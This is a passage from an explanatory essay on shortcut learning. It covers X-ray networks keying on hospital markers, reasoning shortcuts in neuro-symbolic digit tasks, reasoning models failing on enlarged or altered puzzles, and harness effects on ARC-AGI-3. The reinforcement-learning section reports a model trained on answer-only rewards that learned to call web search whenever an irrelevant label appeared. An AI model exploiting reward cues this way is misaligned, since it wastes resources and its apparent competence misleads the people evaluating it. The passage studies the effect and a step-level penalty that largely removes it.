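This shows only that the cue was available, so the researchers also tested whether the pneumonia networks used it. They selected training images so that pneumonia was either equally common at both hospitals or ten times as common at one. A network trained with equal rates did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the training hospitals. A network trained with the tenfold difference did better on new images from the training hospitals, but not on images from Indiana.

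The architecture was the same in both cases, so limited expressiveness cannot explain the performance gap between the training hospitals and Indiana. The link between hospital and disease was probably the main cause. The experiment does not show that the network could have learned to diagnose perfectly, because some X-rays may not contain enough information to make a diagnosis with certainty.

Performance does not always drop at a new hospital. Networks trained only on NIH images or only on Mount Sinai images did about as well on images from Indiana as on images from the hospital where they were trained, though each did worse on images from the other training hospital.

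The problem can be worse when all the images of a disease come from one source. In *AI for Radiographic COVID-19 Detection Selects Shortcuts over Signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2021) studied networks trained on X-rays of COVID-19 patients that came from different collections than the X-rays of people without the disease. A network could therefore answer correctly just by recognising the collection. The networks were almost perfect on new images from the same collections and much worse on images from elsewhere.

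DeGrave and colleagues identified the cues using heat maps and a second kind of network, which they trained to alter an X-ray until it resembled those of the other group. Both methods pointed to features outside the lungs, including the side markers and other text on the image.

They also warn that testing at a new hospital can miss a shortcut, because the same cue may work there too. For example, many hospitals X-ray very ill patients in bed, so a patient's position could predict serious disease at all of them. Conversely, a lower score at a new hospital might only mean that its patients are harder to diagnose. Zech and colleagues changed the link between the cue and the disease, so their experiment is stronger evidence than either result alone.

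Newer architectures do not remove the cause of these failures, because disease rates still differ between hospitals and a network that detects finer detail can also identify the hospital more easily. It is therefore hard to judge from accuracy how often current medical systems rely on such cues. A better test would compare their scores on images where the disease is equally common at every hospital and each hospital has the same mix of patients.

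### Reading digits wrongly and adding them correctly

The markers on an X-ray have nothing to do with the lungs. A network can also use the right part of an image and still learn the wrong meaning for it, if the training labels don't specify what each part means.

This can happen in neuro-symbolic systems, which combine a neural network with fixed rules. In a standard example, a network reads two handwritten digits and an ordinary program adds them. The training data include the correct sum but not the label of each digit.

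Suppose the training data contain only two kinds of example, a 1 with a 3 (sum 4) and a 1 with a 5 (sum 6). The same network reads both images, so it gives every image of a 1 the same reading. Five sets of readings produce all the correct training sums:

| 1 read as | 3 read as | 5 read as | Sum for 1 and 3 | Sum for 1 and 5 | Sum for 3 and 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
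| **1** | **3** | **5** | **4** | **6** | **8** |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| 4 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 2 |

Only the second row is right. The other four have no training errors, so further training on the same examples leaves the network no errors to correct. But they fail on a new pair such as 3 and 5, as the last column shows.

Marconato, Vergari and colleagues (2023), in *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal*, call such a solution a reasoning shortcut and define it formally. Let θ be the network's weights and L(θ) the average log-probability that the whole system gives to the correct training labels. Let p_θ(C | x) be the network's probabilities for the possible readings C of an input x, and p*(G | x) the true probabilities of the underlying digits G. The network has learned a reasoning shortcut if

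L(θ) = max L(θ′) over all weights θ′, and p_θ(C | x) ≠ p*(G | x) for some x.

In words, the labels are as good as training can make them, but the readings are wrong.

Marconato and colleagues also show how to count these shortcuts in simple cases. Let β be the fixed rule, here addition, and let α be a way of turning the true digits g into readings. Then α fits the training data if β(α(g)) = β(g) for every combination g in the data. The number of shortcuts is the number of such α, minus one for the correct reading. In the example above, there are four shortcuts. If the network could read each pair of images as a unit, and so could read a 1 differently in different pairs, there would be 5 × 7 = 35 solutions and 34 shortcuts.

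### Missing information in the labels

These errors occur because the sums do not contain enough information to determine the digits. They do not require a spurious feature, since the network uses the shape of each digit, as it should. They also do not always come from solving an easier subproblem. A network that labels 1, 3 and 5 as 0, 4 and 6 has to distinguish the same three shapes as one that labels them correctly.

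Adding the pair 3 and 5, with its sum of 8, would supply the missing information and rule out all four shortcuts in the table, whereas more images of the same two pairs would not help, however many were added. Requiring the product as well as the sum would also rule out the shortcuts, because only the correct readings give the right products, 1 × 3 = 3 and 1 × 5 = 5.

Marconato and colleagues tested the second remedy on a small set of digit pairs with three neuro-symbolic systems. They scored the digit readings by F1, where 100 is perfect. The systems scored about 0 when trained only on sums, 38 to 78 when trained only on products, and at least 98 when trained on both. The same networks could therefore read the digits, so the low scores were not due to a lack of expressiveness.

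In another experiment, the training data contained 16 of the 100 possible digit pairs, each with two even or two odd digits. One system scored 99.3 on the sums and 0.2 on the digits. Correct labels for some of the digits helped little on their own. Also adding a penalty that encouraged the network to use all ten digits raised the digit scores to 88 or more for two of the three systems.

Even a dataset that contains every possible combination of digits can fail to determine how a network reads them. In one task, the label was the parity of three binary digits. Each label fits four of the eight combinations, so a network that reads all three digits together can exchange those four and still get the label right. All three systems learned a reasoning shortcut in every successful run. When the researchers restricted the networks to reading each digit separately, none learned one. A single reading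 rule that swaps 0 and 1 changes all three digits, which reverses the parity and makes the label wrong.

These mistakes matter when another program uses the readings. Marconato and colleagues give the example of a car that must stop for red lights and pedestrians. A network that mistakes pedestrians for red lights would still stop the car every time. But if the same network were used in an ambulance that may ignore red lights in an emergency, the ambulance would then drive on when a pedestrian was in the road.

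In tests on real driving scenes, a system scored 71.4 at predicting the correct actions and 39.4 at predicting the 21 scene features that were supposed to explain them. Training on feature labels as well raised the feature score to 60.5 but lowered the action score to 68.2.

### Can a network know that it might be wrong?

If the labels cannot determine the correct readings of the inputs, the best a network can do is be uncertain about them. *Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini and colleagues, 2025) studies when this is possible. Its network receives two images, each a 0 or a 1, and the label is whether they differ. Swapping 0 and 1 in both images never changes the label. The network learned to predict the labels in all 20 training runs, but it swapped the digits in 11.

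Suppose the images show a 0 and a 1, so the correct label is "different". To represent the ambiguity about which digit is which, a network would give a probability of 50% to (0, 1) and 50% to (1, 0). But most neuro-symbolic systems assume that the digits are independent given the images, so they multiply separate probabilities for each digit. If each digit has a 50% chance of being a 1, all four combinations get 25%, including (0, 0) and (1, 1), and the label "different" gets only 50%. Such a system can give all its probability to (0, 1) or all of it to (1, 0), but it cannot divide it between only those two.

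This is a real limit of expressiveness, but it does not cause the wrong readings. It only prevents the network from recognising that they might be wrong. van Krieken and colleagues removed the limit with two kinds of more expressive network. A joint network gives a probability to each of the four combinations directly, and an autoregressive network reads the second digit in light of its reading of the first. They trained both with the ordinary loss and with one that rewards equal probabilities for all readings that fit the label:

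| Network | Loss | Labels correct (%) | Digits correct (%) | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | Ordinary | 99.8 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Joint | Ordinary | 99.7 | 53.6 | 45.0 |
| Joint | Equal probabilities | 99.7 | 45.6 | 6.6 |
| Autoregressive | Ordinary | 99.9 | 45.0 | 55.0 |
| Autoregressive | Equal probabilities | 99.9 | 51.0 | 10.2 |

The calibration error is the gap between a network's confidence and its accuracy, in percentage points. With the ordinary loss, the more expressive networks were about as overconfident as the independent one. They could have represented the uncertainty, but training did not lead them to. The other loss made them much better calibrated, but it did not make their readings more accurate because it added no information about which digit was which.

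The loss that rewards equal probabilities can also reduce accuracy when the labels determine the digits. In a second task, the label showed whether both images were 1s. The network can learn what a 1 looks like from the examples with two 1s, then work out the 0s from the other examples. The autoregressive network read 99.9% of these digits correctly with the ordinary loss, but 88.8% with the loss that rewards equal probabilities.

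Reasoning shortcuts are likely to persist in newer systems trained only on final answers, because they depend more on the labels and the rule than on the network. Marconato and colleagues expect them to affect purely neural systems too, when few labels are available for the intermediate concepts. A model that has already learned to recognise digits from other data would probably avoid the mistakes in these examples, since its earlier training supplies the missing information. The risk is greater for new concepts that the model learns only through their effect on the final answer.

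## Present-day reasoning models on altered and enlarged puzzles

Researchers could trace BERT's failures to its training data because they had the data and could change it. Companies that sell the leading language models usually publish neither the training data nor the weights, so outsiders can't rebalance a feature in the data and retrain the model, or inspect its internals for the intended steps. They can still test these models by changing the questions, mainly by enlarging a puzzle or altering a familiar one.

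Most of these tests evaluate reasoning models, which write a long chain of thought before they answer. Writing out steps greatly expands the range of computations a transformer can perform, so having too few layers is unlikely to explain failures on small puzzles.

### Larger puzzles

In *The Illusion of Thinking*, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple (2025) tested reasoning models on four puzzles that can grow to any size. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of n disks from the first of three pegs to the third, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. The player has to move the top n − 1 disks to the middle peg, move the largest disk to the third peg, and then move the other n − 1 disks back on top of it. The minimum number of moves is therefore T(n) = 2T(n − 1) + 1 = 2ⁿ − 1, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

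In another puzzle, River Crossing, several actors and their agents share a small boat. No actor may be with someone else's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too.

A program checked every move and accepted any legal solution, even if it was longer than necessary. With reasoning switched on, Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Tower of Hanoi with five disks (31 moves). The reasoning models' accuracy began to collapse at seven or eight disks (127 or 255 moves). DeepSeek-R1, for example, scored 18.2% with eight disks and close to zero with nine. On River Crossing, most models already failed with three pairs, which takes 11 moves. Past the point of collapse, the models also wrote less reasoning, although they were usually well below their output limit.

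Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had not developed a general ability to solve such problems. In *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by the language model Claude Opus, Lawsen (2025) blamed the experiment instead. The first version of the Apple paper included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three people. These puzzles have no solution, and a model that correctly said so would have scored zero.

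Lawsen also pointed out that long answers may exceed the models' output limit of 64,000 tokens. At about 10 tokens per move, the solution takes some 41,000 tokens for 12 disks and 82,000 for 13. When Lawsen asked several models for a short program that solves the puzzle with 15 disks, nearly all the answers were right, though there were few trials.

The reply began as a joke, but its first objection is correct and its second is partly correct. In a revised version, Shojaee and colleagues dropped the impossible crossings and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. The main result still holds, because the collapse began at sizes well below those removed. The eight-disk solution takes only about 2,600 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes long before the token limit. Lawsen suggests that the models choose to stop early, and cites an answer that broke off with a remark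 about not making it too long.

### Three reasons for a collapse

A model can fail on a large puzzle because it has no method, because it makes a mistake while carrying out a long one, or because it has no room to write the answer. These causes predict different results:

| | No method | Mistake in a long execution | No room |
|---|---|---|---|
| First illegal move | Usually early | Anywhere, so long answers usually contain one | None before the answer stops |
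| Give the model the algorithm | Helps | Little change | No change |
| Ask for a program instead | No help | Helps | Helps |
| Raise the output limit | No help | No help | Helps |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet seems to lack a method for River Crossing with three pairs. Its moves were legal only up to about the fourth, even though the solution is short. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the web contains few examples of larger crossings. The puzzle also requires search, since several combinations of passengers are possible at each crossing, while each move in the Tower of Hanoi follows from a simple rule.

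On the Tower of Hanoi, mistakes in execution explain the failures better. With eight disks, the first error typically came at around move 40 of 255. When Shojaee and colleagues put the algorithm in the prompt, the models' accuracy collapsed at about the same puzzle size as before. The researchers present this as a further sign of weak reasoning, but it is also good evidence that the models were not failing because they lacked a method. The same thing happened on a checker-jumping puzzle, whose solution the models are less likely to have memorised.

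The success with programs is weaker evidence than it looks, because a recursive program for the Tower of Hanoi is a standard textbook exercise that a model may recall. A fairer test would add an unusual rule, such as allowing disks to move only between neighbouring pegs, which raises the number of moves to 3ⁿ − 1.

Random mistakes at a constant rate can't explain the whole collapse either. If a model solves 97% of five-disk puzzles, which take 31 moves, and every move carries the same risk of error, it should solve about 78% of eight-disk puzzles, which take 255 moves (0.97^(255/31)). The actual scores were far lower, so the risk per move must rise with the number of disks or the length of the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also made its first error sooner with 12 disks (before move 50) than with 10 (after move 100), although a constant risk would put the first error at about the same move in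 both.

Shojaee and colleagues tried to rule out random errors by running DeepSeek-R1 at temperature zero, a setting that always picks the most probable next token. The model still failed at eight disks. But this setting removes only the randomness in choosing tokens, and the most probable token can be wrong. Each number of disks also has only one starting position, so at temperature zero the model gives practically the same answer every time, and its score of zero is in effect a single failure.

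*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) separates the length of the answer from the size of the puzzle. It always uses ten disks but asks for only the first c moves, and it numbers the disks in random order so that a memorised solution won't work. Accuracy again collapsed as c grew, so length alone can cause a collapse. The curve fits an accumulation of small random errors, though the fit does not show what those errors were.

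The answer format in *LEAD* (2026), a paper on long chains of reasoning, could show which kind of error a model made. The prompt supplies the best strategy, and the model has to write the position of all the pieces after every move. The model has misapplied the strategy if it chooses the wrong move from a correctly written position, and it has lost track of the pieces if it chooses the right move but writes the new position wrongly.

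Enlarging a problem can also expose a shortcut that works only on small ones. In *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*, Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) asked models which of four assignments of true and false makes a logical formula true. OpenAI's o1 was right at least 98% of the time on formulas four levels deep, but only 35% to 43% of the time at 12 levels, where guessing would give 25%. The models' written reasoning often contained quick ways to rule out options, which work well only when the formula is small. Ruling out options this way is an easier subproblem, but accuracy could also fall with size because models make mistakes in a long calculation, and the scores alone don't show which happened.

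### Famous puzzles made trivial

Malek and colleagues also changed a few words or numbers in each of 97 well-known puzzles so that the answer became obvious.

In one puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all end up the same colour? Each meeting lowers two of the counts by 1 and raises the other by 2, so the difference between any two counts either stays the same or changes by 3. For all the chameleons to match, two counts must reach zero together, so their difference must start as a multiple of 3. The differences here are 2, 2 and 4, so the answer is no.

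The altered version has 15 purple chameleons instead of 13. Every purple one can now meet a yellow one, which turns them all maroon.

Models did much worse on the easy, altered versions of the puzzles than on the originals. GPT-4o solved 75.3% of the original puzzles and 19.6% of the altered ones. The figures were 86.7% and 59.8% for o1, and 87.6% and 74.2% for o3, a later reasoning model.

The wording probably acts as a spurious feature, since a program that worked from the stated rules would find the altered puzzles easier. In ordinary text, a puzzle with this wording nearly always comes with the same solution. The errors support this explanation, because they often follow the old solution. In 22 of its 97 answers to the altered puzzles, o1 gave a wrong answer using almost exactly the reasoning for the original puzzle. Gemini 2.5 Pro did so in 20.

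Right answers can also come from recall. On the altered chameleon puzzle, o1 repeated the argument about multiples of 3, found that it no longer ruled out all the chameleons becoming one colour, and correctly answered yes. This reasoning is invalid, because the failure of one proof of impossibility does not show that something is possible. Its response did not mention that the purple and yellow chameleons could pair off.

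To check that the models could handle the easy logic, the researchers rewrote 64 of the altered puzzles in a new setting. The chameleons became fans of three football clubs, for example. The table gives accuracy in percent on these 64 puzzles for some of the models:

| Model | Original | Altered | Altered and reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 58 | 33 | 52 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 67 | 53 | 70 |
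| o1 | 77 | 50 | 59 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72 | 55 | 66 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80 | 67 | 73 |
| o3 | 73 | 75 | 80 |

Rewording helped all nine models tested, by 5 to 19 points. The gain for o3 is only about three puzzles and could be chance on its own, but chance is unlikely to explain gains in all nine models. The familiar wording therefore caused some of the errors, but apparently not all, since o1 still did much worse on the reworded easy puzzles than on the original hard ones.

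Malek and colleagues infer that the good scores on the originals come at least partly from memorisation. The experiment supports this only indirectly, because a solver who can work out the original might still read the altered version carelessly. A model may also treat the change as a typing error and answer the question it takes the user to have meant. Telling the model that the text is exactly as intended would be a useful further control, as would rewording the hard originals too. If the models had recalled those solutions, rewording should lower their scores on the hard puzzles and raise them on the easy ones.

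### What reinforcement learning adds

Reasoning models get much of their skill from reinforcement learning, in which a model tries answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Researchers can't repeat the training of a commercial model, but they can study the method on small open models.

In *How Does RL Post-Training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen models on the number game Countdown, in which the player combines the given numbers, each used once, to reach a target. For example, 4, 3, 2 and 2 can make 16 as 2 × 2 × 3 + 4. The training puzzles had three or four numbers, and nearly all of the reward depended on a correct answer. The researchers balanced the training data by the form of the solution. Random sampling heavily favours sums, because 120 different expressions reduce to A + B + C + D but only one gives A/(B − C/D).

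The smallest model, with 1.5 billion weights, went on to solve some larger puzzles than it had trained on:

| Numbers in the puzzle | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy (%) | 100 | 83 | 36 | 9 |
| At least one of 32 attempts right (%) | 100 | 94 | 68 | 36 |

In another run, the researchers removed every puzzle built on the form A/B + C, including the versions with four numbers. The model still learned to produce solutions of this form, first with three numbers and then with four. Park and colleagues take this as evidence that reinforcement learning taught the model to combine skills in new ways. But the ordinary text Qwen was trained on earlier almost certainly included expressions like 6/2 + 1. The experiment shows that practice on some forms improves performance on others, but not whether the combination was new to the model.

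Some forms of solution remained hard. When the small model divided one number by an expression containing the other three, as in A/(B − C/D), 61% of its solutions were right, compared with 77% when the three-number expression came first. In the harder form, the model has to write "A/" before it writes the part that makes the division useful. This resembles choosing the first node in the path-finding task, which depends on the rest of the path. In the model with 7 billion weights, the gap was much smaller for division (80% against 83%) and had disappeared for subtraction.

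A reward for correct answers worked fairly well in Countdown, probably because no surface cue reveals a correct expression. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Tool Use*, studied a case where a cue correlates with the reward. They trained a language model on 500 factual questions and 500 mathematics problems, which it could answer with the help of web search or Python code. They added an irrelevant label, such as the source tag "WEB_INDEX_742", to every factual question. The reward depended only on the final answer.

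The trained model was then tested on mathematics problems with and without the label. On a set of school problems, it searched the web 40.1% of the time with the label and 0.9% without it, a difference of 39.2 percentage points. On harder problems, the difference was 19.9 points. In models trained without labels, the difference was at most about 2 points.

Accuracy on the school problems was nearly the same with the label (83.0%) as without it (84.4%), so checking only the final answers would hardly have revealed the habit. With another cue, an instruction about how to format the answer, accuracy fell from 93.4% to 81.6%.

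In training, the label was present whenever searching earned a reward on a factual question, and it never appeared on a mathematics problem. Training therefore never corrected the link between the label and searching, just as it doesn't correct reliance on the cue in the XOR problem if the cue always agrees with the answer.

However, the reverse experiment had almost no effect. When Yang and colleagues attached code-like labels to the mathematics problems, the trained model did not use Python noticeably more often on factual questions than models trained without the labels. The model had improved a lot on factual questions during training, from about 45% to 75%, but hardly at all on mathematics. The researchers suggest that a model associates a cue with a tool only once it has learned to use the tool well.

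The meaning of the label matters too. Code-like labels on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 points, even though the model had learned to search. The evidence that skill matters comes from only two tools, which also differ in other ways. Training the model to use Python well too, then repeating the test with code-like labels, would give stronger evidence.

The researchers largely removed the effect by having a second language model judge each tool call. The total reward became

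R = R_answer − 0.5 × (number of unnecessary calls),

where R_answer is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The label then changed the search rate by at most 0.3 points, and accuracy did not suffer overall.

In *The Paradox of Outcome Optimization*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) give a general argument for checking steps as well as answers. They show that training on final answers favours a shortcut if the shortcut fully predicts the reward and is much easier to learn than the real method. In that case, more data of the same kind does not help. If the shortcut also cannot produce valid intermediate steps, rewarding each step rules it out. These assumptions already contain most of the conclusion, so the argument is mainly useful for identifying what to check in a particular case. In Countdown, for example, the assumption that the shortcut fully predicts the reward probably fails.

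### One model, two test setups

The models in the 2025 puzzle studies are now old, and their scores are weak evidence of how the best current ones perform. A more recent test is ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions. A player has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan a way to win. The ARC Prize Foundation (2026) reports in *ARC-AGI-3* that people can solve all the games. The Decoder reported that every leading model scored below 1% when the foundation released the test in March 2026.

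A score on such a test depends partly on the harness, the software that passes information between the game and the model. The Decoder described an experiment in which Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1% on a familiar game with a hand-built harness, and 0% on an unfamiliar game. The high score evidently reflected help specific to the first game.

Other harnesses contain no knowledge of the games and only affect what the model can remember. The standard one passes on notes that the model decides to keep. The adapted one uses the model maker's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning between moves and to condense long histories. The table compares percentage scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and, for the two later models, from ARC Prize results quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026):

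| Model | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | 62.7 | 99.9 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol (November 2026) | 54.9 | 98.2 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November 2026) | 70.3 | 100.0 |

Earlier in the year, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% with a harness that discarded its reasoning after every action, and 38.3% in OpenAI's own run, which kept the reasoning, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*.

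GPT-6.2 Astra has the same weights in both setups, so its 30-point lower score with the standard harness does not show that it is unable to work out the games. With that harness, the model loses information between moves, and the effect of longer reasoning supports this explanation. GPT-6 Astra's score with the standard harness rose from 38.6% at medium effort to 62.7% at maximum effort, probably because extra reasoning helped the model work out again what it had failed to carry over. With the adapted harness, it scored above 98% at both settings.

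François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, considers general settings fair if every customer can use them and nobody developed them for this test. By that standard the 100% score is a real result, and it shows that at least one current model can solve unfamiliar puzzles of this kind. It does not show how far that ability extends to other tasks. The training data are secret, so outsiders also can't tell how many similar games the model was trained on.

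ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra wrote down a game's rules in its own shorthand and used it to track the position and plan moves. This looks much more like the intended solution than like reliance on a spurious cue. Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of language models, called the results impressive in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), but objected that nobody outside OpenAI knows how the system works or how robust the ability is.

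Outside researchers could test part of this without access to the weights. Under the standard harness, they could change one rule in the model's notes and see whether its next moves follow the false rule, much as Pfungst gave Hans the signal at a wrong number. A model that relies on its notes should make a predictable mistake, then correct the rule when the game contradicts it. Researchers could also keep a game's appearance but change how one object behaves, as Malek and colleagues did with the chameleons. If the model kept playing by the old rule after seeing it fail, recall would be the likely cause.
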